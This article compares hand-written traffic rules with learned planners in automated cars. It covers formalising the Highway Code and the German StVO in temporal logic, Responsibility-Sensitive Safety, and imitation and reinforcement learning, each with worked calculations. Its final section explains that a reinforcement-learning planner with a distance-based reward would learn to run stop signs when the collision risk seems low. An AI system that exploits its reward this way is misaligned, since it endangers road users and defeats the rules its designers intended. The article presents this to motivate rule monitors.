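# Combining learned models with hand-written traffic rules in autonomous driving

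## What a traffic code asks of a driver, and how an automated car makes decisions

An automated car is a road vehicle whose software steers, accelerates, brakes and signals without a person at the controls, at least on some roads and for part of a journey. It is subject to the same traffic code as the human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians around it, meaning the statutes, signs, markings and signals in force in a given place. Regulators have begun to make this an explicit requirement. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). According to UN News (2026), the regulation requires automated driving to match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver, and manufacturers to demonstrate "compliance with traffic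 rules" in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads.

Compliance is hard to define for an automated car because lawmakers wrote traffic codes for people. A computer can compare a measured speed with the speed limit, but many other provisions require a judgment about what is reasonable or safe. Because traffic codes contain both kinds of provision, engineers disagree about how much of a car's behaviour they should write as rules and how much a model should learn from examples of driving.

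### Five kinds of provision

Most of the examples here come from two documents. The United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), cited here in its original wording, committed the states that joined it to bring their national rules into line with a common set. The Highway Code is the British government's guide for road users. According to its *Introduction*, the words MUST and MUST NOT mark legal requirements, which it is an offence to disobey, and "should" marks advice.

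Numerical limits are the simplest provisions. Rule 124 in the Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* reads "You MUST NOT exceed the maximum speed limits" and is followed by a table of limits for each type of vehicle. For an ordinary car, these include 30 mph in built-up areas of England and Scotland, 20 mph in those of Wales, 60 mph on single carriageways and 70 mph on motorways. A computer can check a car's speed against the limit directly. Most of the work is in finding the right limit, which depends on the country, the street lighting, the type of vehicle, whether it is towing, and any sign that overrides the default. Under rule 125, the limit is a maximum and may be too fast for the conditions. In California, *Vehicle Code section 22351* allows a driver who exceeds certain limits to escape liability by proving that the speed was still compatible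 with the state's general duty to drive at a reasonable speed.

Right-of-way rules settle who goes first. For zebra crossings, which are striped pedestrian crossings without traffic lights, rule 195 in the Highway Code's *Using the road (159 to 203)* is "you MUST give way when a pedestrian has moved onto a crossing". For people still waiting to cross, the wording is only "should". A computer with good enough sensors can work out from geometry whether someone is on the crossing, but it has to judge intention to tell whether a person on the pavement is waiting to cross or waiting for a friend. Giving way to other vehicles is similarly difficult to check. The United Nations convention defines it as not continuing if that might force other drivers to change speed or direction abruptly, so checking it requires forecasting what those drivers would have to do.

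General duties of care are not stated in measurable units. Rule 144 forbids driving "without reasonable consideration for other road users". California's basic speed law, reproduced in Los Angeles County Public Works' *Speed Limits*, forbids driving faster than is "reasonable or prudent". The convention requires a driver to keep a "sufficient distance" from the vehicle in front. Engineers can sometimes supply the units. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, a survey of such methods by Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), notes that software can enforce a rule directly once someone has written it as an inequality, such as *d* ≥ *d*<sub>min</sub>, where *d* is the distance to the vehicle ahead and *d*<sub>min</sub> is the smallest permissible distance. There is some guidance for setting a following distance. The convention says the gap must be enough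 to avoid a collision if the vehicle in front suddenly slows or stops, and the Highway Code advises at least two seconds on fast roads and at least double that in the wet. At 70 mph, these minimum gaps are about 63 metres on a dry road and 125 metres on a wet one. But someone still has to decide how much rain makes a road wet, and the resulting formula is an interpretation of the duty. It is hard to see what inequality could express "reasonable consideration".

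An exception suspends a rule in certain conditions. A solid white line on the driver's side of the centre of the road means drivers must not cross it, but rule 129 lets them cross it where necessary, on a clear road, either to get past a vehicle that is standing still or to overtake a bicycle, a horse or a road maintenance vehicle doing no more than 10 mph. Software can estimate the speed and classify the obstacle (a tractor doing 8 mph is not on the list), but it cannot check whether crossing is "necessary" or the road is "clear" in the same way. The exception cannot simply be left out, because a car with only the prohibition would wait behind a broken-down van until someone moved the van.

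The last kind consists of commands from people. Rule 105 begins "You MUST obey signals given by police officers" and extends the duty to traffic wardens and others. These commands outrank lights and signs. The convention recommends a few gestures. One arm raised upright stops everyone except drivers who can no longer stop safely, and outstretched arms stop traffic from any direction that would cut across them. A programmer could easily list these gestures, but it is difficult for a car to recognise that the person in the road is an officer and that the gesture applies to it. A map can't help, because the command exists only while the officer gives it.

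### What the code is good for

Although applying a traffic code takes judgement, an automated car should start from the code, mainly because road users plan around one another's compliance. The convention's preamble gives "uniform traffic rules" as a means to road safety. For example, a driver on the main road can keep going past a side road without negotiating, because the driver waiting there has a duty to give way. A car that broke the rules whenever it calculated that doing so was better might judge a gap correctly and still surprise other road users. But this reliance has limits. The Highway Code warns that another driver may have forgotten to cancel an indicator (rule 104) and that flashing headlights are not an invitation to proceed (rule 111).

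The code also helps to assign fault. Breaking a MUST rule is an offence. Breaking a "should" rule does not by itself lead to prosecution, but under the Highway Code courts may use the breach as evidence "to establish liability", so a manufacturer who treated the advisory rules as optional would be taking a legal risk. British rules already relieve the person in the driving seat of responsibility for how a self-driving vehicle drives while the function is properly in use. After a collision in that mode, whether the car followed the code is a question about the system and the organisations behind it.

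The traffic code is also public, so a court, a regulator or the family of someone the car has hit can compare the car's recorded speed and position with a published rule without having to understand the manufacturer's software.

### One decision at a zebra crossing

Engineers usually divide driving software into four stages: perception, prediction, planning and control. To see what each contributes, suppose a car is travelling at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) and is 40 metres from the point where its path would meet a pedestrian's at a zebra crossing. These figures are invented, but the decision procedure comes from Autoware's *Crosswalk*, the documentation for one module of an open-source driving system.

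Perception turns the output of cameras, radar and laser scanners into a list of objects with positions and speeds. In this case the list contains a pedestrian moving towards the road. The crossing comes from a stored map, and someone must have drawn it there beforehand, according to Autoware's *Crosswalk attribute*. Errors at this stage carry through to all the later ones. Autoware's developers note that their system can mistake a tree or a pole for a pedestrian and stop suddenly.

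The prediction step estimates how each object will move over the next few seconds. If the pedestrian walks at 1.4 metres per second and has 4.2 metres to go, she will reach the meeting point in 3 seconds. If the car keeps its current speed, it will also get there in 3 seconds.

The planner is the part of the software that chooses the car's trajectory for the next few seconds, meaning its path and its speed at each point. Planning often has two layers, as Manas and colleagues describe. The upper layer selects a manoeuvre, such as yielding or changing lane, and the lower one computes the exact trajectory. Autoware's module decides whether to yield by comparing the car's arrival time with the pedestrian's. With the example margins in its documentation, the car may go first only if its arrival time plus 4 seconds is less than the pedestrian's. It may also continue without planning a stop if the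 pedestrian's arrival time plus 13 seconds is less than the car's, because the pedestrian will have crossed well before the car arrives. If both times are 3 seconds, neither condition holds, so the module inserts a stop.

The module then sets a stopping point. Stopping 3 metres short of the meeting point leaves 37 metres for braking, which requires a constant deceleration of *v*²/2*d* = 13.4²/74, or about 2.4 metres per second squared. If that were more than the preferred braking limit, the module would move the stopping point closer to the crossing, but no closer than a fixed minimum distance. If even hard braking could not stop the car there, an optional setting would cancel the stop and the car would drive on.

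The control stage converts the trajectory into commands to the brakes and steering, then measures and corrects any deviation from the plan. The whole cycle repeats many times a second, so the plan changes if a pedestrian turns back.

Rule 195 contains neither the 4-second nor the 13-second figure used in this procedure. The convention requires drivers to approach a crossing without lights slowly enough not to endanger people using it or about to use it. By default, Autoware's car does not slow for a crossing where it detects nobody, although its developers provide settings that reduce speed where something hides part of the crossing from view. If a pedestrian stands at the kerb and does not walk, the module stops yielding after a set time so that the car does not wait for ever. In Autoware's tutorial *Driving through a crosswalk*, the car stops once for a motionless figure on the crossing,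 waits a few seconds, checks that nothing is on its planned path, and goes. It is debatable whether this legally counts as giving way to "a pedestrian who has moved onto a crossing". A hand-written rule in a car's software is therefore an engineer's interpretation of a traffic rule, with numbers that the traffic rule lacks, and it can be wrong even when the software executes it perfectly. Autoware's developers acknowledge that the yielding decision is sometimes too aggressive or too conservative, mainly because the module assumes that the car will hold a constant speed.

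### Kinds of planner, and the limits on where they drive

Autoware's crossing module is a rule-based planner, meaning that it makes choices using conditions and formulas written by engineers. Anyone who can read the conditions can find out why the car stopped. Manas and colleagues write that such planners remain in use because of this interpretability, although their rigidity once put them out of favour.

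A learned planner chooses what to do using a model trained on recorded driving or on trial and error in simulation. No one writes a 4-second margin into it. If the model brakes for pedestrians at zebra crossings, that is because drivers in the recordings braked in similar scenes or because braking scored better in simulation.

In a hybrid planner, hand-written rules and a learned model both affect the chosen movement. For instance, the model might propose a dozen trajectories, and a rule might then discard those that reach the crossing while the pedestrian is on it. Perception relies heavily on neural networks, which are models trained from examples. The definition of a hybrid covers only the choice of movement, so a rule-based planner does not count as one just because a neural network detected the pedestrian.

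Developers test all of these planners in two ways. The easier way is to compare the planner's output with a recording of what a human driver did in the same scene. Its weakness is that the recording doesn't change in response to the planner. If the planner would have braked half a second late, the next frame still shows the view of a driver who braked on time. The other way is a closed-loop test, in which the planner's choices determine what it encounters next. If it brakes late, the car is closer to the crossing and moving faster, and the planner has to deal with that. The Autoware tutorial is a small closed-loop test with a simulated car and a dummy pedestrian.

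A planner only has to handle its operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is approved to drive itself. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of a draft of the UN rules, lists what manufacturers must describe: geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting, and the other road users to expect. The domain therefore determines how much of the traffic code the software needs. A system confined to motorways has little need for rule 195, but it still needs rule 105 because police officers direct traffic on motorways too.

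When an automated car cannot or should not continue a trip, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), a definition from the British standards body, lists mechanical breakdown, failure of the driving system, departure from the operational design domain and a human driver's failure to respond to a takeover request as causes. That definition covers trips that "cannot" continue. A gloss from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) on SAE J3016, the industry's standard vocabulary, uses "cannot or should not", so the system or its designers must judge when stopping is wiser than going on. The appropriate stop also depends on the situation. In the examples in Connected Automated Driving's *Minimal risk condition*, a car with a minor sensor fault on a highway pulls onto the hard shoulder and brakes gently,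 while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward laser scanner stops where it is.

There are three views on how a planner should get its behaviour. One is that engineers should write the rules in a form a machine can check, such as temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. Another is that the car should learn to drive from data, because no list of rules will cover what competent drivers do. The third is that a car needs both, with a learned model to handle the variety of traffic and written rules to limit what the model may choose.

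## The case for writing the rules down

The case for explicit rules is that people other than the programmer can work with them. An inspector can read a written rule, and a test engineer can check it separately from the rest of the software. When the law changes, a developer can find the affected line and edit it. For some rules, a mathematician can also prove that, under certain assumptions, a car that follows them will not cause a particular kind of collision.

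Written rules are easier to update when the law changes. Germany's national traffic code, the Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO), used to require drivers overtaking a cyclist to leave a "sufficient" gap to the side. It now sets a minimum distance, according to a leaflet from ASV Bremen, the city's road authority. In a rule-based planner, the developer changes one constant and reruns the overtaking tests. A model trained on recordings from before the amendment reproduces the gaps drivers left at the time, and it has no line for the rule that a developer could edit. Manas and colleagues also list easier updating as a benefit of storing traffic rules digitally, as the US Federal Highway Administration began to do with a prototype database in 2021.

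All of these benefits depend on a translation, because a legal sentence has to become something that a computer can evaluate.

### From a legal sentence to a number

Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, translate traffic rules into logic in four steps. First they collect the legal sources for a rule, including statutes and court decisions. They then restate the rule and the conditions under which it applies in exact everyday language, so that lawyers can check it without reading logic. Next they pick out the predicates, which are statements about the traffic scene that are true or false at each moment, such as "the truck is in the same lane as the car". Finally they join the predicates into a formula of temporal logic. A monitor, a program that evaluates such formulas, can then check any trajectory that the car has driven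 or the planner is considering.

For a speed limit of 50 km/h, the predicate is *v* ≤ 50, where *v* is the car's speed. The limit applies at every moment, so the formula begins with the operator G, short for "globally" and usually read as "always":

G(*v* ≤ 50)

Many traffic rules have this form. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) contrasts them with descriptions of dangerous events, which mainly need the operators "eventually" and "until".

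Suppose that a car's speed, sampled once a second, is 46, 49, 54, 51 and 48 km/h. A true-or-false monitor returns "false". Signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for measured quantities, also yields a robustness value, a number that says by how much the trajectory satisfies or violates the rule. To compute it, the monitor rewrites the predicate as 50 − *v* ≥ 0 and takes the left-hand side as the margin at each moment, which gives 4, 1, −4, −1 and 2. The remaining steps follow definitions that Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, set out. In the standard version, "not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "eventually" takes the largest value over time. "Always" means "not eventually not", so its robustness is the smallest margin:

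robustness = min(4, 1, −4, −1, 2) = −4

The car was therefore 4 km/h over the limit at its worst moment. This number is more useful to a planner than a true-or-false result. If one candidate trajectory peaks at 54 km/h and another at 70 km/h, a true-or-false monitor rejects both without ranking them, but their robustness values of −4 and −20 show that the first exceeds the limit by less. The robustness value can also serve as a reward when training a model.

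Robustness takes the minimum over time, so it reflects only the worst moment. A car that reaches 54 km/h for one second scores the same as one that holds 54 km/h for ten minutes. Halder and colleagues propose a measure that accounts for the duration of a violation as well as its size. Robustness is also hard to apply when a formula joins a speed rule and a distance rule with "and". The monitor then compares kilometres per hour with metres, so someone has to decide how many kilometres per hour over the limit are as bad as being one metre too close.

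People may also find such formulas harder to inspect than it sounds. Halder and colleagues cite user studies that cast doubt on how interpretable signal temporal logic is. A judge will probably read the everyday-language version from Maierhofer's second step and have to trust that the formula matches it.

### A following distance for the motorway

Unlike a speed limit, the following-distance rule in Section 4(1) of the German traffic code (Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz, *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung*, 2022) gives no number. The gap must, as a rule, be large enough for the driver behind to stop even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. The section also forbids the driver in front to brake hard without a compelling reason. In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues name "safe distance" as one of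 the vague concepts that make compliance hard to monitor.

The version by Maierhofer and colleagues requires the automated car to keep a safe distance from every vehicle ahead of it in its lane. If another vehicle cuts in and takes up the gap, the car has three seconds from the start of the cut-in to restore it. With the predicates' names shortened, the formula is:

G(same lane ∧ in front ∧ ¬ recent cut-in ⇒ safe distance)

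The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and ⇒ means "implies". "Recent cut-in" is itself a temporal formula that is true if the other vehicle began to cut in within the last three seconds. BGN, a German accident insurer, also advises human drivers to restore the gap within three seconds on a motorway.

The remaining predicate, "safe distance", is true when the gap exceeds

*d*<sub>safe</sub> = *v*<sub>r</sub>²/2*b*<sub>r</sub> − *v*<sub>f</sub>²/2*b*<sub>f</sub> + *v*<sub>r</sub>*t*

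Here *v*<sub>r</sub> and *v*<sub>f</sub> are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *b*<sub>r</sub> and *b*<sub>f</sub> are the hardest each can brake, and *t* is the rear car's reaction time. The formula takes the rear car's braking distance, subtracts the front car's, and adds the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. Maierhofer and colleagues set *b*<sub>r</sub> to 10 m/s², *b*<sub>f</sub> to 10.5 m/s² and *t* to 0.3 seconds. With both cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the safe distance is 45 − 42.9 + 9, or about 11 metres. A car following at 9 metres violates the rule. The monitor in this work returns only true or false, but a robustness value for the same situation would be about −2 metres.

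Eleven metres is far less than any driving instructor would accept at that speed. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) implemented the same German sentence as a three-second gap, which is recommended practice in the United States, where its recordings were made. At 30 m/s that is 90 metres, about eight times as far. BGN's advice of two to three seconds outside towns gives 60 to 90 metres. All of these gaps are consistent with the sentence, because it doesn't specify a reaction time or a braking rate. The 11-metre gap would suit a computer-driven car that reacts in 0.3 seconds and has nearly perfect grip. If worn tyres limited the rear car's braking to 8 m/s², the same formula would give 22 metres.

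Maierhofer and colleagues tested their rules on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, most of them on German motorways. About 63% of the vehicles kept the safe distance throughout, 78% kept to the speed rule, and 37% obeyed every rule tested. Because each rule has its own formula, the results show which rules drivers broke, which a single score for "good driving" would not. All the vehicles obeyed the rules on stopping, reversing and forming an emergency lane, but those situations never arose in the recordings, so the perfect scores show only that these formulas raised no false alarms.

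The low score for following distance is harder to interpret. The constants are so lenient that many of the failures were probably real tailgating. But the rule must "always" hold, so a driver fails it by being too close for a single moment, which German courts would not count as a violation. According to Haufe's *Sicherheitsabstand*, a legal commentary, a driver is not at fault if the gap is only briefly too short because the car ahead suddenly braked or changed lane. Courts disagree about whether the driver must have been too close for at least 150 to 200 metres. The formula excuses a cut-in but not sudden braking, so a car following at exactly the minimum distance violates it as soon as the vehicle ahead brakes, even if the following car responds perfectly.

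Rules written about trajectories apply to any planner. *SanDRA* (2025) uses this safe-distance rule to check driving decisions proposed by a large language model. It uses a separate check instead of putting the traffic rules into the model's instructions because the model might interpret the wording ambiguously.

### What a threshold leaves out

The ban on hard braking "without a compelling reason" is harder to translate than the following distance, because there is no physical formula for a compelling reason as there is for a stopping distance. Maierhofer and colleagues therefore replace the reason with a threshold of 2 m/s² and a description of the traffic ahead. If there is no vehicle ahead in the lane, braking harder than the threshold counts as unnecessary. If there is one at a safe distance, the car may not brake more than 2 m/s² harder than that vehicle does. If the gap is too short,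 the rule doesn't limit how hard the car may brake.

These conditions mention only vehicles, so a car that brakes at 5 m/s² for a deer or a mattress on an otherwise empty road violates the rule. Even the fairly gentle stop at the zebra crossing in the earlier example, at 2.4 m/s², would count as unnecessary, although the rule was written for motorways, which have no crossings.

German courts consider why a driver braked. In 2021 a driver braked to a standstill because of a fox near the road, and the car behind ran into her. The other side's insurer paid two thirds of her loss. She sued for the remaining third, about €3,000, and AG Pfaffenhofen (2022), a local court, dismissed the claim. It found that she should not have stopped for a fox and that the driver behind should have been paying more attention. According to the judgment's headnotes, a reason for braking is compelling only if the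 braking protects something at least as valuable as the people and property that the rule protects from rear-end collisions, and a car counts as more valuable than a small animal. Braking that is unlawful for a fox can therefore be required for a child, so a deceleration threshold cannot distinguish the two cases.

An engineer could improve the braking rule by letting the permitted braking depend on what is in the road. The planner would then need a table of which objects justify an emergency stop, and how much risk to the traffic behind is acceptable for each object. People could inspect this table, which is a point in favour of explicit rules. It would also commit the manufacturer in advance to judgments that a court normally makes after the event, once it has heard witnesses.

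A true-or-false rule also cannot express degrees of fault. *Plötzliche Vollbremsung ohne Grund führt zu hoher Haftung*, a news item from the German lawyers' association (Deutscher Anwaltverein), describes a driver who overtook a lorry, moved back into the right-hand lane and braked hard. The vehicle behind ran into him, and the court held him 70% liable. A monitor would report that he had violated the braking rule, and perhaps that the vehicle behind had violated the distance rule, but the two formulas cannot be used to calculate his share of the liability.

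A formal rule can keep some of the vagueness of the legal text. The distance rule applies only "as a rule", and the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) describes work with legal experts on what that qualification means. The work produced two versions of the rule, one that detects certain compliance and one that detects certain violation. A certain violation requires, among other conditions, that neither vehicle belongs to a convoy and that the speed is above 10 m/s, which excludes cars just moving off in a queue. A trajectory that meets neither version's conditions stays undecided. For an investigator, leaving such cases undecided is more honest than forcing a verdict, but a planner still has to choose what to do in them.

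### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a well-known attempt to write rules for driving. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) while working at Mobileye, a company that develops driving systems. RSS is based on the general duty of care in tort law rather than on a particular statute. That duty obliges people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others, and RSS gives one exact interpretation of "reasonable" for drivers.

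The motivation for writing the rules down was a statistical argument against relying on test mileage. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the rate of fatal accidents at about one per million hours of human driving, and suppose that the public will demand a rate a thousand times lower from machines. At 30 mph, a billion hours of driving comes to 30 billion miles. Even a clean record over that distance would prove little, because a system that causes a fatal accident once in *N* hours on average has a roughly 37% chance of driving *N* hours without one. (The paper proves a lower bound of *e*<sup>−2</sup>, about 14%.) And a change to the planning software might introduce a new fault, so the count would have to start again. This is a strong argument against using mileage as the only evidence, but data is still needed. The paper relies on about 100,000 hours of recorded driving to validate the sensors.

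RSS formalises five principles, which in slightly simplified wording are:

1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Take care where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

The first principle leads to a minimum following distance. The worst case is that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is still accelerating, and that the rear car then brakes only moderately. The gap must be large enough for both cars to come to rest without touching:

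*d*<sub>min</sub> = *v*<sub>r</sub>ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*<sub>r</sub> + *a*ρ)²/2*b*<sub>r</sub> − *v*<sub>f</sub>²/2*b*<sub>f</sub>

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. The response time is ρ, and *a* is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time. *b*<sub>r</sub> is the least braking that the rear car must apply, and *b*<sub>f</sub> is the hardest braking assumed for the car in front.

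In one example, two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond and accelerates at 2 m/s² during that time, so it covers 10 + 0.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 21²/8 = 55.1 metres to stop. The minimum gap is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. If the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² instead, its braking distance falls to 27.6 metres and the minimum gap to about 13 metres.

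| Rear car brakes at | Front car brakes at | Minimum gap at 20 m/s | As a time gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40.4 m | 2.0 s |
| 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 12.8 m | 0.6 s |
| 4 m/s² | no upper limit | 65.4 m | 3.3 s |

The top row almost exactly matches the Highway Code's two-second advice. A car with the constants in the middle row would follow at a third of that distance and alarm the people in front. In the last row, the car leaves enough room to stop even if the vehicle ahead stops dead, and on a busy road other drivers would keep moving into that space. All three cars obey the same formula, and only the constants make them drive differently. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between caution and usefulness, and argue that regulators should set the values.

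The formula comes with a proof that the rear car never hits the one in front, provided the gap is safe at the start. If the gap shrinks to *d*<sub>min</sub>, the rear car must make what RSS calls a proper response. For the response time it accelerates by no more than *a*, then it brakes by at least *b*<sub>r</sub> until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped and the gap is still too short, it stays where it is. The car always has room to do this because *d*<sub>min</sub> allows for the worst case. Afterwards it is either stationary or back at a safe distance, and the same reasoning applies the next time the gap shrinks.

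When several vehicles are nearby on the same road, the car calculates the acceleration that each one permits and uses the lowest. Computer scientists have checked part of this reasoning by machine. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study, formalises RSS in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine control decisions with continuous motion, and proves that cars following one another do not collide. The study also compiles the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof.

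The guarantee covers only accidents that the car itself causes, since a car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop other cars from hitting it. It also assumes that the measured positions and speeds are correct. If the cameras miss a stationary lorry, the planner will not keep a safe distance from it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with perception separately, by requiring independent sensing systems that can each detect an object without the other. The proof also assumes that the front car does not reverse or brake harder than *b*<sub>f</sub>, and that the rear car achieves *b*<sub>r</sub>. The 13-metre gap is safe only for a car that can brake at 8 m/s² on the current road surface. The paper allows for different constants on wet or icy roads, but the software has to detect those conditions to apply them.

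### A rule-based planner in one formula

RSS limits what a planner may do when the gap becomes dangerous, but it leaves open how the car should drive the rest of the time. The Intelligent Driver Model fills that gap for the simplest task, which is to follow a lane behind other traffic. Martin Treiber, Ansgar Hennecke and Dirk Helbing published it in 2000 to simulate traffic on motorways. Despite the name, it involves no learning. A map or another module supplies the path, and the model computes the acceleration at each moment:

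acceleration = *a*[1 − (*v*/*v*<sub>0</sub>)⁴ − (*s*\*/*s*)²]

*s*\* = *s*<sub>0</sub> + *vT* + *v*Δ*v*/(2√(*ab*))

The term with *v*<sub>0</sub>, the desired speed, makes the car accelerate on an open road and ease off as it approaches that speed. The term with *s*, the actual gap, slows the car when *s* is small compared with the desired gap *s*\*. The desired gap is the sum of a standstill distance *s*<sub>0</sub>, a time gap *T* multiplied by the speed, and an extra allowance when the car is closing on the one ahead at a speed Δ*v*. The constants *a* and *b* are the maximum acceleration and comfortable braking.

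Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, 40 metres behind another at the same speed. Its desired speed is 30 m/s, its desired time gap is 1.5 seconds and its standstill distance is 2 metres, with *a* = 1 m/s² and *b* = 2 m/s². The desired gap is 2 + 30 = 32 metres. The acceleration is 1 − 0.20 − 0.64, or about +0.16 m/s², so the car gently closes the gap. If the car ahead is travelling at 15 m/s instead, the closing speed of 5 m/s raises the desired gap to 67 metres, and the formula gives braking of about 2 m/s².

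When both cars travel at a steady 20 m/s, the model settles at a gap of about 36 metres. RSS would classify that gap as safe if the rear car is assumed to brake at 8 m/s² and as dangerous if it is assumed to brake at only 4 m/s², even though the driving is the same in both cases. An engineer who combined the model with RSS would have to choose their constants together, or the safety rule would keep interrupting the planner.

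As a planner, the model is about as easy to inspect as software can be, because it has a handful of constants, each with a meaning that a driver would recognise. It also clearly illustrates the main objection to explicit rules.

### Rules that are not in the code

A car controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model will drive through a red light, because the model's formula doesn't include traffic lights. Engineers can work around this by placing an imaginary stationary vehicle at the stop line, but someone has to think of this, and of something similar for level crossings and school buses. Hand-written code follows only the rules it contains, whereas a human learner who had never heard of a level crossing would still hesitate at the sight of a train. The formalised motorway rules have the same limitation. They are written for roads without intersections, and their braking rule has no term for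 an animal.

The usual reply is that people can find missing rules and add them. They can go through the traffic code section by section, and they can run the monitors over recorded drives and look at cases where sensible drivers' behavior doesn't match a formula. *Slow Down, Move Over* describes another method, which uses failures found in simulation to correct the formal model. Once a rule and its test are in the software, later versions of the car have the rule too.

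Formalised traffic rules have gradually come to cover more kinds of road. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) found no comprehensive set in the literature. Maierhofer and colleagues formalised rules for motorways and left urban roads for later work. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, then covered intersections with traffic lights, with signs and with neither. Progress has been slow, though. Manas and colleagues, writing in 2025, still call encoding a whole traffic code arduous and observe that researchers often begin with a subset, such as motorway driving. A new rule may also contradict an existing one, in which case developers need a way to rank them.

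The reply is strongest for rules that lawmakers have already written, because a traffic code is finite and a patient team can work through all of it. It is weaker for the circumstances that a phrase like "compelling reason" covers, because no document lists them. Someone can add deer to the braking rule in an afternoon, but only after thinking of deer or after a monitor flags a car for braking for one.

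## The case for learning to drive from data

Advocates of learning argue that enough recorded driving will include examples of people braking for deer, dogs and fallen ladders, and of people driving straight over paper bags. A model can learn from these examples without engineers having to think of each object beforehand or decide how hard to brake for it.

The same argument applies to local driving customs. On a street narrowed by parked cars, two drivers who meet head-on use small cues to decide who pulls in, such as who is nearer a gap, who slowed first, or whether one is driving a bus. Most drivers do this well but could not state the rule they follow, and the customs vary from city to city. An engineer would have to work out each rule before writing it, but recordings already show what drivers do.

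Driving also involves more situations than anyone can list. Twenty circumstances that may each be present or absent, such as rain, roadworks or a cyclist alongside, combine in more than a million ways, and rules that work separately may work badly together. A learned planner does not need a separate rule for each combination, because training adjusts it to respond similarly to similar scenes. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026), whose experiment is the main evidence below, says that rule-based planners generalise poorly to complex or unfamiliar scenes because they rely on handcrafted logic.

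Wayve and Tesla have both based their products on this view. Researchers at Wayve, a London developer of driving software, described the company's approach in *Reimagining an Autonomous Vehicle* (2021) as "a recipe for driving with machine learning". Tesla switched to learned driving on city streets with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, which customers began to receive in early 2024. The release notes describe "a single end-to-end neural network trained on millions of video clips", which replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code.

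An "end-to-end" system is a single trained system that turns camera images into the car's movement. In the four-stage design, the planner can't use anything that perception leaves out of its list of objects. A human driver would use a pedestrian's glance over her shoulder, but a glance is hard to fit into such a list. An end-to-end network can learn to use the glance if the glance helps predict what drivers did next.

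The argument is weakest for rare situations, because recordings contain few of them. A model trained on encounters with deer may also respond sensibly to an escaped horse, but nobody can confirm this by reading its parameters. Advocates reply that a large fleet encounters rare events often. This helps with events that happen somewhere every week, but much less with events that have never happened.

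### Imitation learning

Imitation learning trains a planner to reproduce what human drivers, or some other demonstrators, did. The developers first cut recordings into examples. Each one pairs a scene (the road, the other road users, the car's own speed) with the trajectory that the driver took over the next few seconds. The model, a formula with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters, receives the scene and outputs a trajectory of its own. A loss function then measures how far the two trajectories differ. A simple version averages the distances between them:

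loss = (1/*N*) Σ |predicted position − recorded position|

Here *N* is the number of positions compared. Suppose a driver slowing for a crossing had travelled 12, 21 and 26 metres after one, two and three seconds, and the model predicted 12, 23 and 32. The errors are 0, 2 and 6 metres, so the loss is 8/3, or about 2.7 metres. The training program calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, then adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over many thousands of examples until the loss on recordings held back from training stops falling.

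The recording shows that the driver slowed, but not why. The loss also gives a 6-metre overshoot on an empty road the same penalty as one that carries the car onto an occupied crossing. Developers can give some examples more weight, but they then have to decide which moments matter.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning replaces the demonstrator with a score. The planner controls a car, usually in a simulator. At each step it chooses an action, the simulator works out what happens next, and a reward function written by engineers returns a number. The aim is to maximise the total over the whole drive, with later rewards counting slightly less:

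return = *r*<sub>0</sub> + γ*r*<sub>1</sub> + γ²*r*<sub>2</sub> + …

The *r* terms are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a constant just below 1. At first the planner acts almost at random. After each batch of drives, the training program raises the probability of actions that led to a better return than expected and lowers the probability of the others. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used method, limits how much each update can change the planner's behaviour, because one lucky drive could otherwise distort it.

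Whether the planner obeys traffic rules depends on the reward. Suppose the car earns one point per metre within a fixed time and loses 1,000 points for a collision. Stopping at a stop sign takes five seconds, which loses it about 50 points at 10 m/s. Running the sign loses it, on average, 1,000 points multiplied by the chance of a collision. The planner will therefore tend to run the sign whenever that chance is below about 5%, which would be an unacceptable risk for a human driver. A larger collision penalty makes the planner more careful at busy junctions, but the reward still favours driving through an empty one. To make the car stop there too, engineers must subtract points for running the sign, which requires a program that detects the offence, such as a temporal-logic monitor.

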